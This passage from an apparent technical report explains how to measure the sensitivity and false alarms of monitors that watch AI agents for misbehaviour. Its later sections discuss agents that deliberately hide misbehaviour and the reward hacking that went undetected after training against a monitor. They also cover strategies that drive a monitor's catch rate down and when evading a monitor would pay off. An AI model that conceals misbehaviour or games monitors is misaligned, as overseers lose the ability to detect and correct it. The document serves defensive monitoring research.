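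The researchers also asked some users for probabilities and recalibrated them with a curve much like Platt scaling. In the groups with 20% feedback, recalibrating each user's answers and then averaging nine of them still missed about 55% of cancerous cells, because the averages were too low. Recalibrating the averages as well reduced misses to about 9%, with about 3% false alarms. This second step preserves the order of the images, so a cut-off below 0.5 could have achieved the same error rates. The lesson for the company is to ask reviewers how likely misbehaviour is and set a threshold on their answers, instead of asking for yes or no.

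Adding more votes doesn't always help. In an earlier experiment that Epping and colleagues reanalysed, 10% of images showed cancerous cells, and individuals missed 51.1% of those images. Majority votes missed more, and the miss rate rose with the number of voters. If three independent voters each miss 51.1%, their majority misses about 52%. Escalating a case when any one reviewer is suspicious would avoid this but would cause more false alarms.

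The company could mix known positives into the review queue and tell reviewers afterwards whether they were right. Reviewers would then see a higher proportion of positives, and the company could measure their sensitivity, but it would have to exclude the added cases when calculating precision. Positives that the first stage discarded never reach the queue, so the company would have to sample unflagged traffic to find them.

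### Choosing the thresholds together

If both monitors are set to a false positive rate of 1% and their errors are independent, reviewers receive about 100 false alarms a day. If they can handle 1,000, the company can lower either threshold. The table shows pairs of thresholds that each produce about 1,000 false alarms a day, assuming both monitors follow the binormal curve.

| Benign trajectories stage 1 passes on | Trajectories stage 2 reads a day | Share of false alarms stage 2 keeps | Pipeline sensitivity |
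|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,100 | 100% | 81% |
| 0.3% | 3,100 | 33% | 85% |
| 1% | 10,100 | 10% | 87% |
| 3.2% | 31,700 | 3.2% | 88% |
| 10% | 100,100 | 1% | 87% |
| 100% | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 81% |

The first and last rows use only one monitor. Relaxing only the second threshold raises sensitivity from 81% to 87%. Relaxing the first stage to 3.2% as well would catch less than one additional positive a day but triple the cost of the second stage.

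These gains assume that the two monitors make independent errors. If the second monitor gave the same scores as the first, every row would have a sensitivity of 81%. To find out how much the second monitor helps, the company can run both on the same labelled cases. For each first threshold, it finds the lowest second threshold that keeps the number of flags within the reviewers' capacity, then picks the pair that catches the most positives. The benign cases should come from traffic flagged at the lowest first threshold under consideration, because stricter thresholds pass on a subset of those. The company needs fresh cases to measure the chosen pair's performance, because the best of many pairs will look better than it is on the cases used to choose it.

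Kramár and colleagues solve a similar problem in which the number of calls to a language model is limited. They start by sending every test case to the language model, then let the probe clear the cases with the lowest scores and flag those with the highest. Each case the probe takes over saves a call and changes the total error by a known amount. Because the low and high ends can be treated separately, the method calculates a curve of added error for each, then repeatedly chooses the step from either end that adds the least error per call saved. To apply this to rare misbehaviour, the company would weight its test cases to match daily traffic when counting both errors and calls.

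Two separate thresholds can still fail to flag a trajectory with an extreme first score because its second score is slightly too low. For cases that both monitors have scored, the most sensitive rule at a given false positive rate ranks them by the joint likelihood ratio of the two scores. If the monitors' errors are independent, this ratio is the product of the separate likelihood ratios, so their logarithms add. The weighted sum of logits in *Constitutional Classifiers++* is a practical approximation of this rule.

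Filling the reviewers' capacity can reduce the number of positives they find, because a smaller share of the flags they see are real. In the 1% row, 87 of about 1,090 flags are real with the relaxed threshold, or 8%, compared with 45% when both monitors keep their original thresholds. If reviewers miss 25% of positives when 8% of flags are real, and 10% when 45% are, they find 65 positives a day with the relaxed threshold and 73 with the original one. The company therefore has to measure how many positives its reviewers recognise at each queue size before it decides how many flags to send them.

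## How can missed cases and the true base rate be estimated in deployment?

Suppose reviewers read all 10,089 trajectories that the company's monitor flags in a day and confirm 90 as misbehaviour. The company then knows the monitor's precision, but not its sensitivity, because nobody has looked for the positives it missed. The review queue would look almost the same whether the monitor missed 10 positives or 810. Missing 10 would mean a sensitivity of 90% and a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, while missing 810 would mean a sensitivity of 10% and a prevalence of 9 in 10,000.

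### Verification bias and its correction

Medical researchers have this problem when mainly people with a positive test have the definitive examination. Sensitivity calculated only from the people examined is then too high, an error known as verification bias. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate it with a hypothetical screening programme for 500 patients. A scan looks abnormal in 100 patients, and 75 of them have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 patients with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%.

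Begg and Greenes published a correction in 1983. It estimates the positives in the flagged group and in the unflagged group separately:

positives in a group = size of the group × share of positives among its reviewed cases

sensitivity = positives in the flagged group / positives in both groups

Two thirds of the biopsies after an abnormal scan found cancer, which implies about 67 cancers among the 100 patients with abnormal scans. One eighth of the biopsies after a normal scan found cancer, which implies 50 cancers among the 400 patients with normal scans. The corrected sensitivity is 67 / 117, or 57%. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* applies the same reasoning to the combined results of several tests.

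The correction assumes that within each group, reviewed cases are like unreviewed ones. A company would violate this assumption if it reviewed unflagged trajectories only after complaints. Suppose reviewers read 1,000 such trajectories and find 5 positives. Applying that 0.5% rate to all 989,911 unflagged trajectories gives about 4,950 missed positives a day and a sensitivity of 1.8%. Reviewing a random selection of unflagged trajectories, called an audit sample, avoids the problem.

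Even with random selection, the result depends heavily on a few cases. In Cronin and Vickers's example, the corrected sensitivity would be 77% if the 40 biopsies had found two cancers, 87% if they had found one, and 100% if they had found none. Cronin and Vickers also describe a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. A single missed case among the women examined would have reduced it to 70%.

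### What a random audit sample finds

If the company audits 5% of its unflagged traffic, reviewers read about 49,500 trajectories a day, but no single day's audit can give a sensitivity estimate close to the true 90%. The monitor catches 90 positives a day and misses 10, so the audit sample contains 0.5 missed positives on average. On 60% of days it contains none, and the estimated sensitivity is 100%. On 32% of days it contains one, which stands for 20 missed positives, so the estimate is 90 / 110, or 82%. With two, the estimate is 69%.

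The daily estimates are also slightly too high on average, at 91.5%, because the uncertain number of misses is in the denominator of sensitivity. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) describes this bias for document searches. The company should therefore add up the counts over a longer period before dividing. In 30 days it would find about 15 misses, and usually between 8 and 23. The estimated sensitivity would then usually be between 85% and 94%, but reviewers would have read almost 1.5 million trajectories.

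In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) calculate how many labels such audits require for social media platforms, which must report the accuracy of their automated moderation under EU law. If 0.1% of the posts left online break the rules, estimating that share to within 20% takes 95,941 labels. The company's misses make up only 0.001% of unflagged traffic, so estimating their share with the same relative precision would take about 9.5 million labels.

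People can't read that many trajectories, so a language model would have to do most of the reviewing, and its false alarms would be the main problem. A model with a false positive rate of 0.1% would report about 50 benign trajectories a day from the audit sample, but only one real miss every two days on average. If every report were counted as a real miss, 50 reports a day from a 5% sample would imply 1,000 missed positives a day and put the monitor's sensitivity at about 8%. People therefore have to check every report, which is feasible at 50 a day.

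Reviewers will overestimate the monitor's sensitivity if they overlook a larger share of positives in the audit sample than among flagged trajectories. Suppose the monitor catches 90 positives and misses 10. If reviewers recognise 90% of the positives among flagged trajectories but only 60% of those in the audit sample, they will count 81 caught and 6 missed, for a sensitivity of 93% instead of 90%. Such a difference is plausible because positives that escape the monitor are often subtle and reviewers almost never see one in an audit sample.

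### Sampling more heavily near the threshold

Reviewers can find more misses by concentrating on trajectories that scored just below the threshold. On the test set, lowering the threshold raised sensitivity from 90% to 95% and the false positive rate from 1% to 5%. If deployment is similar, five of the ten daily misses are among the 40,000 trajectories that scored between the two thresholds, and the other five are among the remaining 950,000.

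When trajectories have different chances of selection, the estimate must weight each selected one by the inverse of its chance. If reviewers read one in 40 trajectories from a group, each miss they find there counts as 40. The table shows four ways to divide the same 49,500 daily reviews when the true number of misses is 10 a day.

| Audit plan | Daily reviews just below the threshold | Daily reviews of lower scores | Misses found in 30 days | Standard error of the estimated misses per day |
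|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 2,000 | 47,500 | 15 | 2.5 |
| Optimal allocation | 8,400 | 41,100 | 38 | 2.1 |
| Half in each group | 24,750 | 24,750 | 97 | 2.5 |
| Everything just below the threshold | 40,000 | 9,500 | about 150 | 4.1 |

The last plan finds ten times as many misses as a random sample but gives a worse estimate. Reviewers read only 1% of the lower-scoring trajectories, so each miss they find there adds 100 to that day's estimate. The company would choose this plan if it mainly wanted examples for improving the monitor, and the optimal allocation if it mainly wanted to estimate the monitor's sensitivity.

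The optimal allocation gives each group reviews in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its labels. For rare misses, that standard deviation is roughly the square root of the group's share of misses. The gain depends on how well the scores separate misses from benign trajectories. In the table, the variance is 32% lower than with a random sample. If nine of the ten misses were just below the threshold, it would be 79% lower.

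Wei and colleagues found similar savings when they searched for personal attacks in six Reddit forums. They sorted comments into eight groups by a classifier's score and needed 15% to 42% fewer labels than with random sampling. They recommend labelling a small pilot sample from each group first to decide how many labels each group should get. This worked where 1.5% to 7% of comments were attacks, but at the company's miss rate the pilot samples would probably contain no missed cases, so the company would have to base its allocation on the test set.

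A poor allocation makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), which uses language models' stated confidence to audit their answers, explains that the score only divides the population into groups. The estimate is valid because cases are sampled at random within each group and then weighted.

Importance sampling extends the idea by giving each trajectory its own chance of selection. According to *Low-Shot Validation* (2021), which uses the method to test image classifiers on rare categories, that chance must be above zero for every case that could occur. The scores are often badly calibrated for rare categories, so a method that relies on them too heavily might almost never select a low-scoring miss. The company could set a minimum chance of 1%, which would limit any trajectory's weight to 100.

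Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) used weighted sampling on agent transcripts in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*. Their scanners are prompted language models that look for flaws in a benchmark, such as answers the agent can find in its files. For each benchmark, human reviewers aimed to review 25 transcripts that a scanner had flagged and 25 that it had not. The researchers wanted 100 confirmed positives but struggled to find that many, so the intervals are wide. One scanner's sensitivity to broken tools was 74%, with a 95% interval from 42% to 100%. The reviewers could also see the scanners' output, which may have made their labels agree with it more often.

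### Estimating prevalence from the flag rate

An operator could try to estimate prevalence without any reviews. The share of trajectories the monitor flags depends on prevalence, sensitivity and the false positive rate. Rogan and Gladen solved this relationship for prevalence in 1978:

prevalence = (flag rate − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

The company's monitor flags 1.0089% of traffic, so the formula gives 0.000089 / 0.89, or 1 in 10,000. This estimate is correct only because the example uses the exact false positive rate. The table shows the estimates when the company assumes a false positive rate of 1% but the true rate is slightly different. The true prevalence is 1 in 10,000 in every row.

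| True false positive rate | Flags a day | Estimated positives per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98% | 9,889 | −1.2 |
| 1.00% | 10,089 | 1.0 |
| 1.01% | 10,189 | 2.1 |
| 1.05% | 10,589 | 6.6 |
| 1.20% | 12,089 | 23.5 |

An error of a hundredth of a percentage point in the false positive rate doubles the estimate, and an error of two hundredths can make it negative. The company's test set leaves far more uncertainty than this, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 2.3%. Even if the company knew the true and false positive rates exactly, chance variation in the number of false alarms would make the estimate negative on about one day in five.

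Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give a formula for the variance of the estimate:

variance = [f(1 − f) / n + s(1 − s)p² / m + q(1 − q)(1 − p)² / r] / (s − q)²

Here f is the fraction of n deployment trajectories that the monitor flags, p is the estimated prevalence, s is the sensitivity measured on m positives, and q is the false positive rate measured on r benign trajectories. For the company, the third term, which comes from uncertainty in q, is about 2,000 times the first, and the second is negligible. The standard error of the prevalence estimate is 0.5 percentage points, or 50 times the prevalence itself. Estimating prevalence to within 50% would take about 19 million labelled benign trajectories.

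In Edwards and colleagues' example, 12 of 225 pregnant participants in East Africa (5.3%) had a positive rapid test for HIV. The test's specificity came from a study with only 32 uninfected people, one of whom had a false positive. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. It would be 5.7% if none of the 32 had tested positive and about −1% if two had.

A stricter threshold makes the method more useful. At a false positive rate of 0.01%, where the binormal curve gives a sensitivity of 71%, a 10% error in the false positive rate changes the prevalence estimate by 14% of the true prevalence. The same relative error at a false positive rate of 1% changes the estimate by 11 times the true prevalence.

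*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the Rogan-Gladen formula to language models that grade other models' answers. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, warns against reusing a judge's error rates for a different model. On biology questions, one judge's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.09 for one model's answers and 1.38 for another's. Someone who used the same error rates for both models could confidently conclude that the worse one was better. The same problem can arise with a monitor when the company introduces a new agent. If the new agent's harmless work raises the false positive rate from 1% to 1.05%, misbehaviour will seem to have become more than six times as common.

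*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) generalises the formula to any number of classes. Its method, black-box shift estimation, uses labelled data to measure how often the classifier confuses each pair of classes, then solves for the class shares that would produce the predictions seen in deployment. The classifier's scores don't need to be calibrated. With two classes, the result is the same as Rogan and Gladen's.

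Like the prevalence correction, the method assumes that only the proportions of the classes change (label shift). If a new kind of harmless task raised the false positive rate to 1.2%, as in the last row of the table, the method would attribute all 2,000 extra flags to misbehaviour.

The method by Saerens and colleagues estimates prevalence from the full range of scores, using a form of expectation-maximisation. It corrects every score for a provisional prevalence, using the formula for calibrated scores, then averages the corrected probabilities to get a new provisional prevalence. It repeats these steps until the value stops changing.

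This estimate can't be negative, and it can use very high scores that few benign trajectories reach. But it needs accurate calibration at those scores. Suppose half of the positives score above some high level, and 0.1% of benign trajectories do too, although the calibration implies only 0.05%. If the method used only whether each score was above that level, it would estimate about 1,100 positives a day instead of 100.

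Reviewing flagged trajectories avoids these problems because it removes the false alarms. With 90 confirmed positives, the day's prevalence was at least 0.9 in 10,000, whatever the false positive rate. Adding the weighted misses from the audit to those 90 gives an estimate of the total. If reviewers can't read all the flags, they can read a random tenth and count each confirmed positive ten times.

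### Planted positives

The company could also plant known positives among the records the monitor reads and count how many the monitor flags. If the company planted 200 and the monitor flagged 180, the estimated sensitivity would be 90%, with a 95% interval from about 85% to 94%. An audit sample would need about 1.5 million reviews for similar precision. Planting also tests the whole system, because a planted trajectory counts as a miss if a logging fault keeps it from reaching the monitor.

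The result applies only to the kind of misbehaviour that the company planted. In the earlier example of a spectrum effect, planting only obvious cases would give an estimated sensitivity of 90%, when the true figure is 72%. Mohl and colleagues created synthetic violations to help develop their scanners but left them out of all their reported performance figures.

The company also needs to track what happens to every planted case. *Four Ledgers, Not One Score* (2026) examines a system that turns synthetic spoken care reports into structured notes. Its developers planted 69 errors in 47 notes, but only 22 of those notes, all from the same batch, had a usable final review. A detection rate calculated from those 22 notes might not apply to the other batches.

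### Comparing the monitor with independent reports

Employees sometimes notice misbehaviour on their own. Comparing their reports with the monitor's flags allows a capture-recapture estimate, a method that biologists use to count animals. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and later see what share of a second catch has marks. The Lincoln-Petersen formula estimates the total as:

total positives = found by the monitor × found by employees / found by both

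Suppose the monitor finds 2,700 positives in a month and employees report 40, and the monitor also flagged 36 of those 40. The estimated total is 2,700 × 40 / 36 = 3,000. The estimated sensitivity is the share of employee reports that the monitor flagged, 36 / 40, or 90%.

The formula assumes that the two sources find cases independently. *On the estimation of population size* (2017) notes that in public health, people on one list are often more likely to be on the other, which makes the estimated total too low. Obvious misbehaviour would also lower the estimate, because employees and the monitor are both more likely to notice it.

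Suppose 1,800 of the month's 3,000 positives are obvious and 1,200 are subtle. The monitor catches 90% of the obvious ones and 45% of the subtle ones, or 72% overall. Employees report 2% of the obvious ones and 0.25% of the subtle ones, 39 in total, and the monitor flags about 34 of these. Sensitivity estimated from the reports is therefore 87%, and the company would conclude that the monitor misses about 340 positives a month when it misses 840. OpenAI's comparison of its monitor with employee reports could have the same weakness, as GovAI pointed out.

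The bias can also go the other way. If the company acts on flags quickly, employees may never see the misbehaviour the monitor caught, so their reports will consist mostly of cases it missed. Employees may also not bother to report a case they know the monitor has flagged.

Two monitors can serve as the two sources, as two inspectors do in *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017), but monitors often miss the same cases. In the earlier example with 500 test positives, each monitor caught 450 and 420 were caught by both, so the monitors caught 480 between them. The formula estimates a total of 482, which implies that about 2 positives escaped both monitors, but 20 actually did.

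### What follows from finding nothing

An audit that finds no misses still gives an upper bound on how many there are. The rule of three assumes that reviewers recognise every positive, so the bound has to be higher if they don't:

share of missed positives ≤ 3 / (number of reviews × reviewer sensitivity)

Mohl and colleagues' sample sizes follow this pattern. To rule out a violation rate of 5%, they need about 75 transcripts in which no violation is found if reviewers catch 80% of violations, and about 120 if a scanner that catches 50% does the review.

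The table shows the bounds for the company if one day's audit of 49,500 trajectories finds nothing, assuming the monitor caught 90 positives that day.

| Reviewer sensitivity | Upper bound on missed positives a day | Lower bound on the monitor's sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60 | 60% |
| 80% | 75 | 55% |
| 50% | 120 | 43% |

Human reviewers alone would give a much weaker bound. At 50 trajectories a week, they would read 2,600 in a year. Finding no misses among those 2,600 would still be compatible with more than 1,100 missed positives a day and a sensitivity of only 7%.

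*The probability for a Pap test to be abnormal is directly proportional* (Bigras and de Marval, 2005) reports a real audit of this kind. Researchers gave 13,842 women two tests for precursors of cervical cancer, a Pap test and a test for the virus HPV. Both tests were negative for 12,508 women. The researchers invited women from this group at random until 502 had had a biopsy, and none had a serious lesion. Among women with at least one positive test, biopsies found 82 serious lesions.

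Bigras and de Marval report a sensitivity of 97% for the HPV test, with an interval from 92% to 99%. But finding no serious lesions in 502 biopsies is compatible with a rate as high as 0.6%, or about 75 missed lesions among the 12,508 women. The test's sensitivity would then be about 56%. Bigras and de Marval also combine their biopsies with those from two other studies, for a total of 1,926 without a serious lesion. If the groups are comparable, the upper bound falls to about 20 missed lesions and the lowest plausible sensitivity rises to about 82%.

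Reviewers' false alarms make it harder to show that the monitor misses few cases. Studies of animal disease often allow for false positives by accepting a certain number of positive results, as *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* describes. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints*, which is about a tapeworm infection, warns that this depends on knowing the test's specificity. If researchers assume too many false positives, they may dismiss real cases and wrongly declare a region free of disease. Suppose the company expects 50 false reports a day from its audit, but the reviewer produces only 45. If the company received 50 reports and dismissed them all, it would overlook five real misses, which represent 100 a day in all unflagged traffic.

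Checking each report individually avoids this error, and the company can then combine results from many days. After thirty days without a confirmed miss, it could estimate that the monitor missed at most about two positives a day on average if reviewers recognised every positive, or four if they recognised half. These bounds apply only to misbehaviour that reviewers can recognise. If an agent hid its actions from both the monitor and the reviewers, the audit would find nothing, however often the agent misbehaved.

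## What changes when the misbehaving system can adapt to the monitor?

So far, the company has treated prevalence and sensitivity as fixed features of its traffic, measured them, and used them to choose a monitor and a threshold. This stops working if an agent's behaviour depends on what the monitor can detect, because changing the monitor can then change how often agents misbehave and how they do it.

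### Accidental, trained and deliberate misbehaviour

An agent that deletes the wrong files because it misread an instruction would have done the same with the monitor switched off. It is therefore reasonable to treat the prevalence of accidental misbehaviour, and the monitor's sensitivity to it, as fixed as long as the agent, its tasks and the monitor stay the same.

Misbehaviour can also adapt without the agent intending it. If a developer penalises a model during training whenever a monitor flags it, training discourages the misbehaviour that the monitor detects but not the misbehaviour it misses. The prevalence of misbehaviour and the monitor's sensitivity to it are well defined for the finished model, but values measured on an earlier model may be badly wrong.

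An agent that deliberately conceals misbehaviour takes the monitor into account, so prevalence depends on whether the agent expects to be caught, and sensitivity depends on how it chooses to misbehave. The same is true of people who use an agent for fraud or hacking. Both numbers can therefore change without any update to the agent or the monitor.

### Training against a monitor

In a study of agents that tamper with unit tests, OpenAI lowered one agent's reward during training whenever a monitor flagged its reasoning. This agent cheated less and completed more tasks honestly than one trained without the penalty, but the monitor detected almost none of the cheating that remained. OpenAI recommends against putting strong pressure of this kind on the reasoning of frontier models. The monitor read only the agent's reasoning, so the result doesn't show how much cheating a monitor that also read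 the actions would have missed.

This kind of training makes the number of alarms a misleading measure of misbehaviour. Suppose it reduced the company's positives from 100 a day to 40 and the monitor's sensitivity from 90% to 5%. True alarms would fall by 98%, from 90 a day to 2, but misbehaviour would fall by only 60%, and missed positives would rise from 10 a day to 38.

A developer can guard against this by keeping a separate monitor out of training and using it only for measurement. It may not have to be as capable as the agent, since Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found in OpenAI's experiments that GPT-4o could effectively monitor the stronger model o3-mini. But if the two monitors tend to miss the same cases, training against one will also reduce the sensitivity of the other.

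Developers can also test directly how much a model's reasoning reveals. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduces such tests and studies how the results change with reinforcement learning, pretraining and the amount of computation a model uses to answer. Deliberate concealment in the reasoning currently seems hard for models, a limitation that OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* describes as reassuring. The limitation may not last, and it doesn't prevent an agent from concealing what its actions do.

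### Average and worst-case sensitivity

Suppose testers try three strategies for misbehaving, and the monitor catches 95%, 90% and 30% of the attempts, respectively. With equal numbers of each, its average sensitivity is 72%. The same monitor would average 91% if the strategies made up 80%, 15% and 5% of the attempts.

For accidental misbehaviour, the right proportions are those in deployment. But an agent that can choose its strategy sets the proportions itself. If it uses only the third strategy, the monitor's sensitivity would be 30%, and the company would miss 70 of its 100 daily positives instead of 28, while the number of flags would barely change.

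Testers can therefore report the worst case, the lowest sensitivity across the strategies they tried. This can reverse the ranking of two monitors. A monitor that catches 65% of attempts with each strategy has a lower average sensitivity than the one above, but its worst-case sensitivity is more than twice as high.

Worst-case figures depend on how hard the testers searched, which is the main objection to them. One team might try three strategies and report a worst-case catch rate of 30%, while another searches for a month and finds a strategy that the same monitor catches only 10% of the time. Apart from sampling error, the reported rate is an upper limit on the true worst-case rate, and a developer can make it look better by searching less. Figures are comparable only if the searches were similar, so testers should report how many strategies they tried, how long they spent and what they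 knew about the monitor. A very thorough search may also find strategies that no real agent would use, which makes the figure too pessimistic for deployment.

Small samples can make a monitor's worst-case sensitivity look too low. If a monitor catches 80% of attempts with each of 20 strategies, and testers run 25 attempts per strategy, the lowest measured sensitivity will typically be about 64%. Testers can correct this by running fresh attempts with the lowest-scoring strategy.

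### Adversarial tests of intent

Testers searching for a monitor's worst case have to know whether each trajectory contains misbehaviour. This is straightforward when the misbehaviour is a concrete outcome, such as confidential data leaving the network. Storf and colleagues, for example, checked automatically whether the agent had completed its harmful side task.

Misalignment classifiers, which look for agents that knowingly act against their instructions or their developer's rules, are much harder to test. Suppose an agent leaves a security flaw in a program. If the agent states in its reasoning that the flaw is deliberate, the trajectory is clearly positive. If the record contains only the code, a reviewer can't tell whether the flaw was deliberate or an honest mistake.

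Searching for trajectories that the classifier misses tends to produce ones that people can't label. These aren't clear failures of the classifier, so its worst-case sensitivity has no definite value. The test trajectories also usually come from a helpful model that testers told to misbehave, so it is unclear whether the label should describe the model's intentions or the testers'.

Testers can still measure a misalignment classifier's sensitivity on clear cases from many different settings. A classifier that passes this test can find clear misbehaviour in real traffic and provide examples for research. But finding nothing is only weak evidence that no system is deliberately hiding its misbehaviour. For an adversarial test, it is better to define positives by their outcome, whatever the agent intended.

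### When misbehaviour pays

Inspection games are mathematical models of how a monitor affects prevalence. They involve an inspector and someone who may have a reason to break the rules. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) covers cases where the inspected party can also manipulate the data that the inspector tests.

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives a simple condition for breaking the rules. Suppose that undetected misbehaviour brings a gain, detected misbehaviour brings a loss, and following the rules brings neither. The expected payoff from misbehaving is:

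(1 − sensitivity) × gain − sensitivity × loss

This is positive only if:

sensitivity < gain / (gain + loss)

If an agent would lose as much from being caught as it would gain from undetected misbehaviour, it benefits on average from misbehaving only when the monitor's sensitivity is below 50%. If the loss is nine times the gain, a sensitivity above 10% is enough to deter it. The relevant sensitivity is the one for the strategy the agent would use. With equal gain and loss, an agent that can use a strategy that the monitor detects 30% of the time still benefits on average from misbehaving, even if the monitor's average sensitivity across strategies is 72%.

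False alarms weaken deterrence because they also penalise those who follow the rules. In Avenhaus's model, sensitivity then has to exceed:

(gain + false positive rate × cost of a false alarm) / (gain + loss)

The extra term is small at a false positive rate of 1%, unless a false alarm seriously harms the person or agent it concerns.

Because the prevalence of misbehaviour depends on the monitor, a better monitor can have lower precision. Suppose that without a monitor, the system would have 100 opportunities a day to benefit from misbehaving. In 80 of them, misbehaviour stops being worthwhile once the monitor's sensitivity reaches 75%, and in the other 20, once it reaches 95%. The table compares two monitors on one million trajectories a day.

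| | Weaker monitor | Better monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 60% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 0.5% |
| Positives a day | 100 | 20 |
| True alarms | 60 | 18 |
| Missed positives | 40 | 2 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | 5,000 |
| Precision | 0.60% | 0.36% |

If the better monitor had deterred nobody, its precision would have been 1.8%. A company that judged the two monitors by precision, or by the number of real cases each found, would keep the one that misses 20 times as many as the other.

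Avenhaus describes a similar misunderstanding about ticket inspections in Munich, where the city treasurer complained in 1997 that fines covered only about half of what the inspectors cost. Low income from fines doesn't by itself show that inspections are useless, because if inspectors checked every passenger, everyone would buy a ticket and there would be no fines. Avenhaus also suggests that the checks were not random enough, because regular fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors in time.

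An operator that cuts back on monitoring because it finds little misbehaviour can make misbehaving worthwhile again. In Avenhaus's model with false alarms, complete compliance is stable if the inspector credibly announces a strict enough policy in advance and keeps to it, but not if the inspector remains free to stop checking. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) extends this to an inspector with a limited number of inspections. If the inspector commits to a random schedule, the other side follows the rules as long as inspections remain. A company whose reviewers always use up their weekly quota by Thursday would lose this protection on Friday.

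Some misbehaviour may remain even under the best policy. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, study organisations that assess applicants with a classifier and can also audit their claims. In one example, an applicant fakes a claim when the chance of detection is 5% but earns a real qualification when the chance is 40%. When applicants differ in how much they would lose if caught, the best single audit rate deters some but not others. Because audits sometimes lead to false accusations, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find it best to audit just enough to deter gaming.

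### Whether deterrence works on AI models

Deterrence makes sense for people who misuse an agent, because they can lose their accounts or face prosecution. It can work on the agent itself only if the model predicts that it will be monitored and the consequences of detection affect its decisions. Neither condition holds for accidental misbehaviour. Avenhaus reports that his results hardly change when he allows for passengers who forget their monthly ticket, but if most of a company's positives are accidents, deterrence can do little about them.

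The loss from detection may also be close to zero. When Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, the agent can usually try something else. If the loss is zero, the formula gives a threshold of 100%, so an imperfect monitor can't deter the attempt, though blocking it still prevents the harm. The loss could be large if the developer would retrain or withdraw a model after a single confirmed case and the model wants to avoid that. A company can't look up these values the way it could look up a fare and a fine, so it can't calculate the sensitivity it would need.

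It could instead run an experiment, telling agents about the monitor in a random half of staged tasks and comparing how often they misbehave in each half. Testers would need to verify the outcomes without the monitor, because otherwise better concealment would look like deterrence. The earlier finding that awareness of evaluation has influenced alignment tests suggests that telling agents about the monitor could change their behaviour, but it is not evidence that models weigh the penalty against the gain.

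Training can produce a similar result even if the system doesn't weigh the gain against the loss. Reinforcement learning makes behaviour more common if it earns more reward than the alternatives. If undetected cheating earns a reward and detected cheating a penalty, the reward acts as the gain and the penalty as the loss, so training favours cheating over an honest failure when the monitor's sensitivity is below the same threshold. Training removes strategies that the monitor usually catches but can leave those it usually misses. This would explain why almost all the remaining cheating in OpenAI's experiment went undetected.

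### Classifiers designed for a response

Strategic classification is the problem of finding classifiers that still work after people have responded to them. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) start *Strategic Classification* with the observation that children with more books at home tend to do better at school. If a school selected students by the number of books at home, parents could buy books that nobody reads. In the paper's model, a player called Jury publishes a classifier, and another called Contestant can then change the input at a cost. Contestant does so only if a better result is worth more than that cost.

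Under certain assumptions about costs, Jury does best to raise the threshold by as much as Contestant would pay to raise its score. If a school wants families with at least 100 books, and parents would buy up to 50 to get their child admitted, the school should require 150. The drawback is that a family that already has 100 books now has to buy 50 more.

For a monitor, the equivalent drawback is more false alarms. Suppose concealment can lower an agent's score by two points on the logit scale before it stops being worthwhile for the agent. To catch the same misbehaviour as before, the company would have to lower its threshold by two points. The scores of benign trajectories don't change, so with the exponential tail fitted earlier, the false positive rate would rise from 0.1% to 1.2%, or from about 1,000 false alarms a day to about 12,000.

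Hardt and colleagues tested their method on review spam from a Brazilian social network. They estimated how much revenue a spammer would lose by changing each feature of a message. Removing a link to malware, for example, would lose a lot of revenue because the message would no longer serve its purpose. Their classifier did better than a standard one even when there was only a little gaming and the cost estimates were inaccurate. Monitors for agents can likewise concentrate on steps that the misbehaviour requires, such as moving stolen data somewhere, which an agent has to do however it describes its work.

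For general cost functions, Hardt and colleagues prove that even getting close to the best classifier is computationally intractable under standard assumptions. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that even finding a classifier that no small change would improve can be intractable. Hardt and colleagues also argue that keeping a classifier secret is not robust, because information can leak and outsiders can often learn about a classifier from its decisions.

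### Thresholds for uncertain conditions

Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon (2006), in *A Framework for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, point out that an intruder can partly control the base rate, the detection rate and the false alarm rate. They therefore limit how far the intruder can shift each rate, calculate the loss at every threshold under the worst combination of shifts, and choose the threshold where that loss is smallest.

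A test of this used a simple detector that looks for one kind of attack in computer logs, with a penalty of 850 for a miss and 100 for a false alarm. The evaluation data included 13 attacks among 81,108 program executions. The threshold with the lowest average penalty caught all 13, at 0.0283 per execution. On three other weeks of data, which stood in for live operation, the same threshold's average penalty rose to 0.0693, even though attacks were less than half as common.

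The robust version allowed for 10% of attacks escaping any threshold and for a slight increase in false alarms. This led to a stricter threshold with a worst-case cost of 0.0519. Its actual cost in the operation weeks was 0.0273.

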